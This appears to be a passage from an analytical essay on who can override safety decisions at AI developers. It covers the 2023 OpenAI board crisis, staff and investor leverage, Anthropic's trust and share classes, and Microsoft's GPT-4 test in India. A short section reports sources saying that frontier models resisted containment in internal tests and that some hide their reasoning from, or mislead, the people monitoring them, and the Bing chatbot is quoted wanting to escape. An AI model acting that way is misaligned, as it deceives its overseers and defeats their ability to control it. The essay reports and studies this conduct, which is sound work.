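| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Hold firm |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | Reverse |

Without Microsoft's offer, the chance of a mass departure might have been 0.3, because employees would have had to find jobs separately, probably at different companies, and give up their unvested shares. Microsoft's willingness to hire everyone, keep the team together and replace the shares could have raised it to 0.8. The directors would then have done better to reverse their decision to fire Altman, even though they had learned nothing new about him.

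Toner's testimony fits this account closely. She said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission, made the employees' threats significantly more credible, and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

The offer may also have made a mass departure look worse to the directors. If OpenAI's researchers had scattered, their work would at least have slowed down. If they had all moved to Microsoft, it would have continued at a company with no nonprofit board above it. Directors who shared Campbell's view of Microsoft might have considered that worse than losing the company, so suppose it was worth −5 to them instead of 0. Holding firm is then worth 10 − 15p on average, where p is the chance of departure, and they should reverse once p exceeds 0.4. A board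 can therefore be easier to defeat if it worries about where its staff will go as well as about losing them.

Concessions have a similar effect. D'Angelo kept his seat under the final deal, and the new board was to oversee an investigation of the dismissal. If those terms raised the value of reversing from 4 to 6, the directors should have given in at a chance of about 0.27.

Nobody knows how likely the signers were to quit. Only a few people had resigned by Monday, and signing the letter carried little risk once most colleagues had signed. Refusing may have been harder. Hundreds of employees had been showing support for Altman online, and people familiar with the situation told The Irish Times that staff had pressed Sutskever to change sides. But competitors were recruiting aggressively that weekend, and the head of Salesforce, a software company, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers'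 salaries, so many signers could have left quickly.

In text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati told Altman that the letter would not matter because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". She thought they preferred an empty OpenAI to one led by Altman. If so, the threat would not have moved them, however likely employees were to leave. The directors gave way within two days, so either she had misjudged them or they found the prospect of an empty company worse as it came closer.

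### Were the employees a rival authority?

The staff met the first two parts of the test for a rival authority before the board gave in. They based their claim to legitimacy on the mission they had joined to pursue and the work they had done for it, and that claim did not depend on who was right about Altman. Losing 747 people would also have been a severe penalty.

The last question is whether people followed the staff's claim over the formal decision, and some of the evidence predates the reversal. The board still wanted Altman out when Murati confirmed to him, in the same text messages, that D'Angelo knew she had rehired him. The directors then had to find another interim chief executive. Shear held the title from Sunday night, but on Tuesday Altman was discussing the new board with Microsoft.

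The directors' later explanations also suggest that they responded to a threat rather than to persuasion. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. McCauley said the board reversed course after staff began to side with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore the previous arrangement. Neither is reported to have said that new evidence had made Altman seem more honest. That weekend, the employees met the standard for a rival authority rather than a lobby.

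The employees did not act alone, however. Microsoft's job offer made leaving plausible, and executives helped organise the pressure. Altman, the dismissed chief executive, asked Murati whether it was time to send the staff's letter to the board. On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support, so that researchers would not leave for Google DeepMind or Musk. This planning does not make the employees' anger less real, but by discussing when to send their letter, Altman was using their authority as well as benefiting from it.

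The employees' power also faded quickly. They gained no lasting right to be consulted, and a year later OpenAI dissolved the team Campbell worked on, having already closed its superalignment team. Campbell told the court she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). If other safety researchers signed for the same reason she did, they avoided the move to Microsoft but got a board that knew less about their field.

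### Employees who asked for more caution

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team with him, resigned the same month. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers not to enforce agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked developers not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

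The people who signed the 2023 letter told the directors what to decide and named a penalty for refusing, while those who signed the 2024 letter wanted directors to hear more from staff. Hearing more from staff would make a safety body better informed without taking any decision away from it.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked in safety, alignment or policy, asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reports that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and the mission that had attracted them. Seventeen months earlier, one of them, Rosemary (Rosie) Campbell, had signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

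Another, Todor Markov, wrote that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people while doing nothing to restrain the company's growth. He also called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about what he knew of OpenAI's exit agreements, which barred departing staff for life from disparaging the company. OpenAI did not comment directly on those allegations, but said that the nonprofit would remain, that the mission would stay the same, and that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was. It noted that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic.

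The twelve had a claim to legitimacy but could not punish OpenAI, so they were critics rather than a rival authority. They could still take their case elsewhere, and several also signed an open letter that month opposing the planned restructuring. OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control in the structure that two state attorneys general accepted in October 2025, though it is hard to say how much the former employees contributed to that.

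In 2026 the pressure also came from current employees. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was quoting an essay by Amodei, his chief executive, so he was hardly challenging the company's leadership.

The broadest account of staff opinion is *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely, because these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a misleading version of it.

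Some of Mills's sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some with direct knowledge of the models feared that their leaders would choose profit over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It also said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's objection to internal-only use is reasonable, because an unreleased model can do harm too. Employees who favour keeping a model in-house are therefore not necessarily asking for more caution.

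### Who speaks, who leaves and who holds shares

Mills's sources can't be treated as a representative sample of the workforce, because people who are alarmed by a model have more reason to call a reporter than people who think it is fine. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees believe its newest model cannot be released safely. If 10 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else talk to a reporter, the reporter hears from 20 alarmed employees and 8 others. About 71 per cent of the sources are alarmed, compared with 20 per cent of the staff.

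These numbers are invented, and the bias can also run the other way. Someone with shares to lose, or an agreement not to criticise the company, may keep quiet about a serious danger. The alarmed employees may be right even if they are few, since those who have tested a model know more about it than a colleague in sales. Their findings matter more to a safety body than their number.

The trial witnesses were not a random sample either. Musk's lawyers called Campbell because her evidence helped their case. But under cross-examination she conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of xAI, Musk's own company, which makes her seem less partisan.

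Departures change who is left to object. Campbell said that when her team was dissolved, about half its members left OpenAI rather than take other jobs there. Markov went to work for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. That is a reason for some caution about his criticism, but his move also left OpenAI with one less sceptic. Hirschman described this drawback of exit. An executive who then finds little opposition to a launch may mistake that for agreement.

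Holding company shares probably made many employees more inclined to support Altman in 2023. OpenAI was arranging a tender offer that would have let employees sell some of their shares, and his dismissal put the value of those shares in doubt. Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although the amounts presumably varied a great deal. An employee could sincerely believe that saving the company served humanity and also have a financial reason to believe it.

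Owning shares does not determine what employees will do, though. Markov told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. He spoke anyway, which makes his account more credible, at least as to motive. Shares can even give employees a reason to be cautious when an accident would wipe out the shares' value. They are more likely to discourage caution when delay has an immediate cost and the harm is uncertain or would fall mostly on people outside the company.

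### When staff power helps a safety body

Employees who want caution usually have a weaker exit threat than those who want to protect the company. Suppose executives value a launch at 10 if their safety team stays and 8 if it leaves, while postponing the launch is worth 4. Launching is worth more than waiting even if the team is certain to resign, so the threat doesn't work. In 2023, by contrast, the whole workforce was threatening to leave, which would have left the directors with no staff. How well an exit threat works depends on how badly the company needs the people making it, and has little to do with whether they are right about the risk.

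A small safety team therefore has to rely mainly on what it knows. It can strengthen a safety body by giving it test results that executives might have left out, if the body is willing to act on them. The team's position would change if the engineers who train the models sided with it. If losing those engineers reduced the value of a launch from 8 to 0, executives would have to postpone once the chance of departure passed 0.6, just as the directors had to reverse their decision. This is one reason the doubts Mills describes could matter, if they have spread beyond the safety teams.

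Staff are also more likely to accept a safety decision when they lose little by it. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed one version of a product, and OpenAI kept the underlying model for later work. Dismissing Altman threatened everyone's job and a share sale. Employees have less reason to unite against a body that can stop a single release without endangering the company.

It also helps if the body can show its reasons. Engineers can examine a test in which a model deceived its users, but the directors in 2023 asked staff to accept that their chief executive was dishonest, partly on the word of colleagues who did not want to say so publicly. Neither Murati nor the board explained the decision to employees in any detail, and Nadella said he never got a clear explanation either. By Monday most staff had heard far more from Altman's supporters than from the people who dismissed him.

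Finally, it matters where unhappy employees can go. Campbell backed Altman because she thought the likely alternative was worse for safety. If employees could have moved to a more careful company, her reasoning would have favoured letting them leave, and the directors might have found it easier to stand by their decision.

The hardest case for a safety body would be a long delay to a major product that most staff want to release, at a company where many of them hold shares. Anthropic has now gone public, so news of such a delay could affect its share price within hours. No publicly known case yet shows a safety body winning that kind of dispute.

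## Can investors override a safety mandate?

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO) of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $94 billion in all. Anthropic's directors may give up profit for safety, and the investors who bought these shares have almost no power to stop them. Scholars disagree about whether such arrangements work. Some think that taking votes away from investors does little to protect a company's mission, because employees and suppliers who share in the profits have stronger ways to apply pressure. Others worry that the people appointed to protect the mission will go too far and damage it.

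### How amoral drift works

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* builds on a 2017 theory by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Amoral drift is the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time, even when many shareholders would rather keep them.

It begins with a bidder who offers to buy the company and make it more profitable by dropping a costly commitment. Suppose shares in a careful AI developer are worth $100, and a bidder who plans to skip most safety tests offers $110. Suppose also that every shareholder dislikes this plan enough to give up $30 a share to prevent it. A person who owned the whole company would refuse to sell. But Hart and Zingales think that shareholders care about harm only as far as they feel responsible for it, and someone with a few shares out of millions knows that the bid will almost certainly succeed or fail whatever they do. If q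 is the chance that their own decision settles the outcome, they sell when

10 > 30 × q

which means whenever q is below one third. In a large public company q is close to zero. Everyone therefore sells, and the bidder wins control of a company that all its owners wanted to keep careful.

Directors can anticipate a takeover bid, so a board that wants to stay in charge may drop the safety commitment first, which leaves a bidder with no extra profit to offer. Many directors also believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so a company can drift away from its commitment even without a bidder.

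Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could write the commitment into the company's charter, give some shares more votes than others, or install a board that shareholders cannot replace. These remedies all take power away from shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of them, but the Harvard chapter argues that they were defending themselves against the wrong people. Both were private companies at the time, without many small shareholders who might sell to a bidder. But they could not afford to pay their engineers and computing suppliers entirely in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to start-ups, so they paid partly in shares.

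Those payments created superstakeholders. A superstakeholder gains when profits rise, as an ordinary shareholder does, but can also withhold something the company needs to survive. Employees at most firms have a reason to resist a single-minded pursuit of profit, since a firm can increase profits by keeping wages low or laying people off. The chapter argues that these risks matter little to AI engineers, who can easily find other work. Their shares can also gain value very fast. A share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

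Microsoft had even more leverage. It had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, much of it apparently as credit for its own cloud services. Its share price fell on the news of Altman's dismissal. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

The chapter's main evidence is the board's defeat in November 2023, and it describes its own account of what happened as speculation. The episode is weak evidence of drift, which is supposed to be gradual. At least one employee, Rosie Campbell, signed the staff letter out of concern for safety and not simply to protect her shares. The theory seems to predict who has leverage over an AI developer more reliably than how they will use it.

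### When guardians do too much

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter agree that people appointed to protect a mission may give in to commercial pressure, but they think the opposite danger has received too little attention. They studied mission guardians, people or bodies with the power to put a company's stated purpose above its investors' returns. They focus on guardians who choose their own successors and whose mission is sharply at odds with investors' interests. They found only three companies with such guardians: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

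Little restrains guardians of this kind. Investors usually cannot dismiss them, so a guardian can make a very expensive mistake and keep the job. A company also cannot easily tie their pay to success, because nobody can measure "benefiting humanity" the way they measure profit.

When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors control the ice-cream maker's board. They could override Unilever to protect the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled operations and finance. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private.

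In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they considered those sales inconsistent with the mission. The announcement set off boycotts of Unilever and several lawsuits, and a number of American states sold their Unilever securities. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses three years later.

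Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what the guardians themselves wanted. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The dismissal nearly wiped out the investors, and some of the researchers most concerned with safety, including Sutskever, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result.

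Their account of Ben & Jerry's is open to another interpretation. Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights, so the case could equally show that a profit-seeking owner will override a mission once it becomes expensive. The directors might have avoided defeat by keeping quiet, but the sales would have continued anyway. They were worse off only because the arrangement became permanent.

Fried and Reiter's sample is also very small, as they acknowledge, and Ben & Jerry's guardians worked well enough for most of their history. They do not claim to know whether insulated guardians at OpenAI are good or bad for society. They doubt that guardians at one or two developers achieve much, since competitors without guardians will rush to take up whatever the careful companies decline.

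The two arguments are compatible. Guardians with strong formal rights but little leverage may start a fight they cannot win, which is roughly what happened in both of Fried and Reiter's examples.

### OpenAI after October 2025

OpenAI's investors originally accepted a cap on their profits of up to 100 times their investment. That cap would hardly have constrained Microsoft, whose $13 billion could have grown to $1.3 trillion before reaching it. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured and replaced these capped interests with ordinary shares. It said at the time that Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent of the new company, the OpenAI Foundation about 26 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. Later fundraising may have changed those figures.

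The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company's shares but controls the company because it has a separate right to choose the directors. Fried and Reiter note in a summary of their paper that the Foundation appoints all of them and can veto major transactions. On questions of safety and security, the directors' legal duties require them to ignore investors' interests entirely.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the restructuring did little to reduce the risk of another meltdown, because investors still cannot remove the guardians. But investors could put pressure on the structure itself, without making threats, by offering less for shares in a company that can ignore them. Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure made it difficult to go public at a reasonable valuation.

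### Anthropic's trust and its share classes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance investors' financial interests against a stated public purpose. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic did not think this was enough, because the law permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answer to the public if they don't. So Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors, and elect a majority of the company's directors.

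Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its IPO, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, up to 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1 per cent on most matters | No |
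| T | The trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's founders get their control from a single Class F share. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google, two of the businesses with the most leverage over Anthropic, hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary votes.

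This arrangement blocks the takeover that Hart and Zingales described. A bidder could buy every Class A share and still be outvoted by the founders on most votes and by the trust on most board seats. Existing investors seem to have accepted this. *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, in The Information, reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the plan, according to people familiar with it.

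The trust's control of the board is less secure than its majority suggests. It elects four of seven directors, and the founders' votes can elect the other three. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the matter to an employee vote. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, will sit on the committee.

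That director could have the deciding vote because the other six seats are evenly divided. Mowshowitz (2026) probably meant this when he wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Amoral Drift* warned that employees with shares could push a company toward profit from outside its formal rules, but Anthropic has now given them a formal role in choosing a guardian's director.

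The trust's powers over particular decisions are also uncertain. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. The opening summary in Anthropic's prospectus mentions only the power to elect and remove directors. If that is the trust's main power, it can stop a launch only by appointing directors who are willing to do so. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both held seats that the trust fills.

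### Can investors still remove the trust?

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much less likely than OpenAI to have a meltdown, because its investors have a "kill switch". A large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's legal advisers described this power as "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. The required majority was to grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

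A critic drew the opposite lesson from the same power, arguing in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Even without the kill switch, the trust's enforcement rules favour investors. According to *Amoral Drift*, Anthropic's advisers said that the company and certain large groups of stockholders could sue to enforce the trust. Stockholders are unlikely to sue trustees for approving a profitable but dangerous model, though they might well sue over decisions that cost them money.

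A kill switch also leaves guardians with the least power when the stakes are highest. Investors would probably not organise a vote over a delay that cost them little, but they would have a strong reason to do so if the trust's directors held back the company's most valuable model for a year. That model is also likely to be the most capable, and it may be the one that most needs holding back.

It is unclear whether the switch survived the IPO. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company's charter contained no such mechanism in early October 2026. Under that charter, even converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the prospectus allows for the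 possibility that the trust's stock might one day cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", but this does not settle who could end the stock's existence.

If the kill switch still exists, the new share classes may have changed who can use it to end the trust. If it requires three-quarters of all votes, investors could not succeed without the founders, because the Class F share has 50.1 per cent of the votes. If it instead requires the holders of three-quarters of the company's stock by value, other investors, including some employees, could outvote the founders. Each of the seven founders has about 240 million Class A shares, and the company has roughly 17 billion shares in all (Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million are about 5 per cent), so the founders together own only about a tenth of the company.

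### Votes, money, computing power and withdrawal

Investors have other ways to influence a developer, and these work quite differently from one another.

Voting is the most visible way investors could override a safety mandate, and probably the weakest. Lichtenberg quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. OpenAI's investors do not choose its directors. No shareholder vote is publicly known to have changed a safety decision at either company.

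Conditions on funding have had more effect. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank disclosed that its planned investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI could fall to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, though it also had other reasons to do so. Investors may not have gotten everything they wanted, because two attorneys general insisted on keeping the nonprofit in control. The episode is still good evidence that funding conditions can influence how a developer governs itself, although it did not involve an investor changing a decision about whether a model was safe.

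An investor's conditions can discourage caution even if they don't mention safety. If an investor will pay only when revenue reaches a target, a company that delays a launch can lose the payment as well as the sales. Google agreed to provide Anthropic with another $20 billion, subject to conditions, and later bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the IPO. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), that purchase left $10 billion available under the agreement.

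Anthropic now has enough money to refuse any single investor. It had about $131 billion on hand before the IPO, by Mowshowitz's count, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale. But it also has large spending commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that its filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, while Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A long pause in sales would eventually force the company to raise more money from investors, who could then set new conditions.

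An investor that supplies computing power can apply pressure much faster than one that supplies only money, because a developer can operate for months without new funding but cannot run its models without servers. OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft since Altman described that danger. In the October 2025 deal, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, though OpenAI also committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

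Anthropic's suppliers have developed closer financial ties to it. Broadcom provides computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November. This makes Broadcom a superstakeholder, but cutting off Anthropic would endanger the payments Broadcom receives from it and reduce the value of Broadcom's Anthropic shares. No supplier is publicly known to have threatened to withhold computing power to change a safety decision.

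Investors' threat to withdraw played a part in the November 2023 decision about who should lead OpenAI. *Amoral Drift* notes that outside investors were pulling out of the planned purchase of employees' shares and considering whether to value their OpenAI stakes at zero. This is the closest thing to a documented investor override, but the decision was about leadership, and investors were only one source of pressure.

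Now that Anthropic is public, its shareholders can sell at any time. Selling takes no cash from the company, because the money passes between investors. But it lowers the share price, which reduces the value of employees' shares and what Anthropic could get for new ones. This could lead staff to oppose a delay even if no large investor objects. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra despite nervous investors, which suggests that such pressure has limits.

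The clearest case of an investor affecting a release involved none of these channels, and it led to tighter restrictions. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors, and its findings about Fable 5 reportedly led to the government's order in June 2026. The order may not have made anyone safer, but it is evidence that an investor's intervention does not always favour a faster launch.

### When a contract right becomes a rival claim

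An investor that uses a right the company has granted, such as a vote to end Anthropic's trust (if stockholders still have that vote), is acting within the formal order, even if the company becomes less safe as a result. This changes when an investor uses a right over one thing to gain control of another. Suppose an investor may withhold its next $10 billion if revenue misses a target. The safety body delays a model, revenue falls short, and the investor withholds the money, as the contract allows. Now suppose the investor instead offers to waive the target if the company launches the model by Friday. The contract lets it waive the target but gives it no say over the launch. If it claims that ownership entitles it to decide, and the directors comply because they need the cash, it has become a rival authority.

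Contracts can also give two parties a claim to the same decision. Ben & Jerry's directors were responsible for the mission and the brand, and Unilever for operations and finance, but a licence to sell ice cream involves all of these. Each side could sincerely believe the other had taken its authority. Releasing an AI model concerns both safety and money, so a contract that leaves "safety" to one body and "business" to another risks the same dispute. Naming the body that decides on releases, and whose consent it needs, would be safer.

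These distinctions are harder to apply while the trust agreement is unpublished, because Anthropic's employees cannot easily tell whether an investor who demanded the trustees' removal would be entitled to it.

A right can also influence people without anyone using it. Fried and Reiter expect the kill switch to deter Anthropic's guardians from going too far. If the kill switch leads the trustees to choose directors who would never delay a valuable model, investors will have got their way without voting or making a threat. The shortage of documented overrides is therefore weak evidence that investors have little influence over safety.

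## Can contractors and business partners avoid safety review?

A year before Microsoft helped to choose OpenAI's new board, it had affected a release more directly, as the company that distributed OpenAI's models to customers. A developer writes its safety rules mainly for its own staff, but other organisations do much of the work. Distributors build the model into products that they sell. Suppliers employ people to label training data and check the model's output, and outside evaluators look for dangerous behaviour before launch.

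### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the two companies had established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. A model that met agreed capability thresholds was to be reviewed before its "first release or downstream deployment". That wording seems to clearly cover testing GPT-4 on users of a Microsoft search engine.

Microsoft tested a Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, on users in India in late 2021, according to *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search*. OpenAI shared a much stronger model with Microsoft in summer 2022, and by November Indian users were complaining that Sydney was rude. Semafor found a forum post from a user whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". The complaints went to Microsoft's customer service, where a representative asked whether this was "a Bing issue".

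Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the test in a June 2024 New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. He said he was told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout. His account is second-hand, but he had little to gain from it. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and was prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

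OpenAI's directors also learned of the India test late. At a meeting in December 2022, Altman reportedly assured them that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. Altman did not mention the test, and Tasha McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting, according to Madhyamam's April 2026 article *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored", but Windows Central, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes the test as "a major breach of confidence".

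It is less clear who at OpenAI knew beforehand. Madhyamam reports that nobody told the company's leaders at the time, but also that OpenAI had advised against the test. These claims are hard to reconcile. In the second, Madhyamam may have confused the test with the public launch of Bing's chatbot in February 2023. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft that building the early model into Bing could produce "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, and that Microsoft went ahead.

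Microsoft's account has apparently changed. In 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the India tests had used no OpenAI models. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 in India. Both statements could be partly true, because the testing began months before OpenAI handed over GPT-4. The people who complained in November 2022 could have been talking to that model, although those who tried Sydney in 2021 could not. OpenAI's spokeswoman responded to the 2024 report by defending the company's safety record in general terms.

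Another difficulty is that Shaw mentioned a "predecessor", while Microsoft's 2023 statement presented the joint board's process as two years old and listed GPT-4 among the models it had reviewed. If a different body did that review, people at both companies may have been unsure in 2022 whose approval they needed. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), which does not suggest a well-established routine.

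Rosie Campbell raised the India test in court in May 2026. She said the model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", TechCrunch reported. Microsoft's lawyers mostly questioned witnesses to establish that Microsoft had not been present for the events they described.

Campbell's argument seems right to me in substance, and it does not depend on the model being dangerous.

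If people may skip a review whenever the risk looks small, they are relying on the judgement that the review exists to check. Exempting trials on a limited group of users could keep a board from being overwhelmed, and such trials may be a sensible way to find faults, but the faults found in the Indian trial persisted. In February 2023 the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape its search engine, and both companies hurried to reassure the public, as Fortune (2023) reported.

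### Did Microsoft defeat the board or go around it?

A rival authority prevails over a formal decision, but in India the safety board had made no decision because nobody had asked it for one. Microsoft's engineers therefore never had to choose between an order from the board and an order from their managers. Microsoft also belonged to the arrangement it bypassed and had helped to write the rule, so it was more like a ministry that ignores its own government's law than a warlord.

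The board's response matters more. If Kokotajlo is right, the board found out and let the rollout continue. Its members may have agreed with Campbell that this model was fairly harmless, or they may have doubted that Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's money and servers, would accept a refusal. Microsoft had real authority over the release only in the second case, and the public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

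The February launch is a weaker example of rivalry than it seems, because OpenAI's warning was advice and, by Shaw's account, a review body had approved the release. A distributor that launches with approval despite a warning has followed the rules, even if the product then behaves badly.

### What distributors control

A distributor decides which products use a model, who gets them and when. According to a 2023 report in the Lokmat Times, Microsoft's licence covered Bing, Office, Windows and its Azure cloud service, although only a few of its teams could see OpenAI's code and model weights. The relationship has continued, and in September 2026 Microsoft began selling GPT-6 Astra through Foundry, its platform for businesses that build with AI (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*).

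A forum post, *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, argues that if OpenAI has to share its models with Microsoft, OpenAI's own caution mostly doesn't matter, because Microsoft's choices will determine whether anyone deploys an unsafe one. Its author later qualified the argument. Bing's chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4 without the human-feedback training that OpenAI had already completed, which suggests that Microsoft did not have immediate access to everything. The argument holds only to the extent that the contract obliges the developer to share a model it considers unsafe.

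Distributors may also have their own safety rules. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft said that under its Frontier Governance Framework it may deploy a model rated low or medium risk with suitable safeguards, while a high or critical rating leads to further review and mitigation.

Two reviews are safer than one if each reviewer works as though the other did not exist. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of serious faults. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 50 per cent, together they would miss 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5), which is more than the 20 per cent a single careful reviewer would miss.

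Some faults may also fall outside both partners' reviews. Bing's chatbot combined OpenAI's model with Microsoft's search system, so its behaviour depended on both. OpenAI could test the model thoroughly without seeing what it did with live search results, and Microsoft could test the search system while assuming that OpenAI had checked the model. A joint board is a good solution, provided that the partners submit the finished product to it.

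Warnings can also fail to get from one company to another. In 2024 a Microsoft employee asked his company's board to investigate its legal department. He said the department had made him take down an open letter to OpenAI's directors about the risks of DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. This is one side of a dispute, and an employer has some legitimate interest in what its staff publish about a partner. Still, because he worked for the distributor, his own managers stood between him and the developer's directors, who could act on the warning.

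### People who label and moderate

Labellers rate a model's answers or flag harmful material, and a developer can use their judgements to train the model and its filters. No labeller can block a launch, but together they decide what a rule means in thousands of borderline cases.

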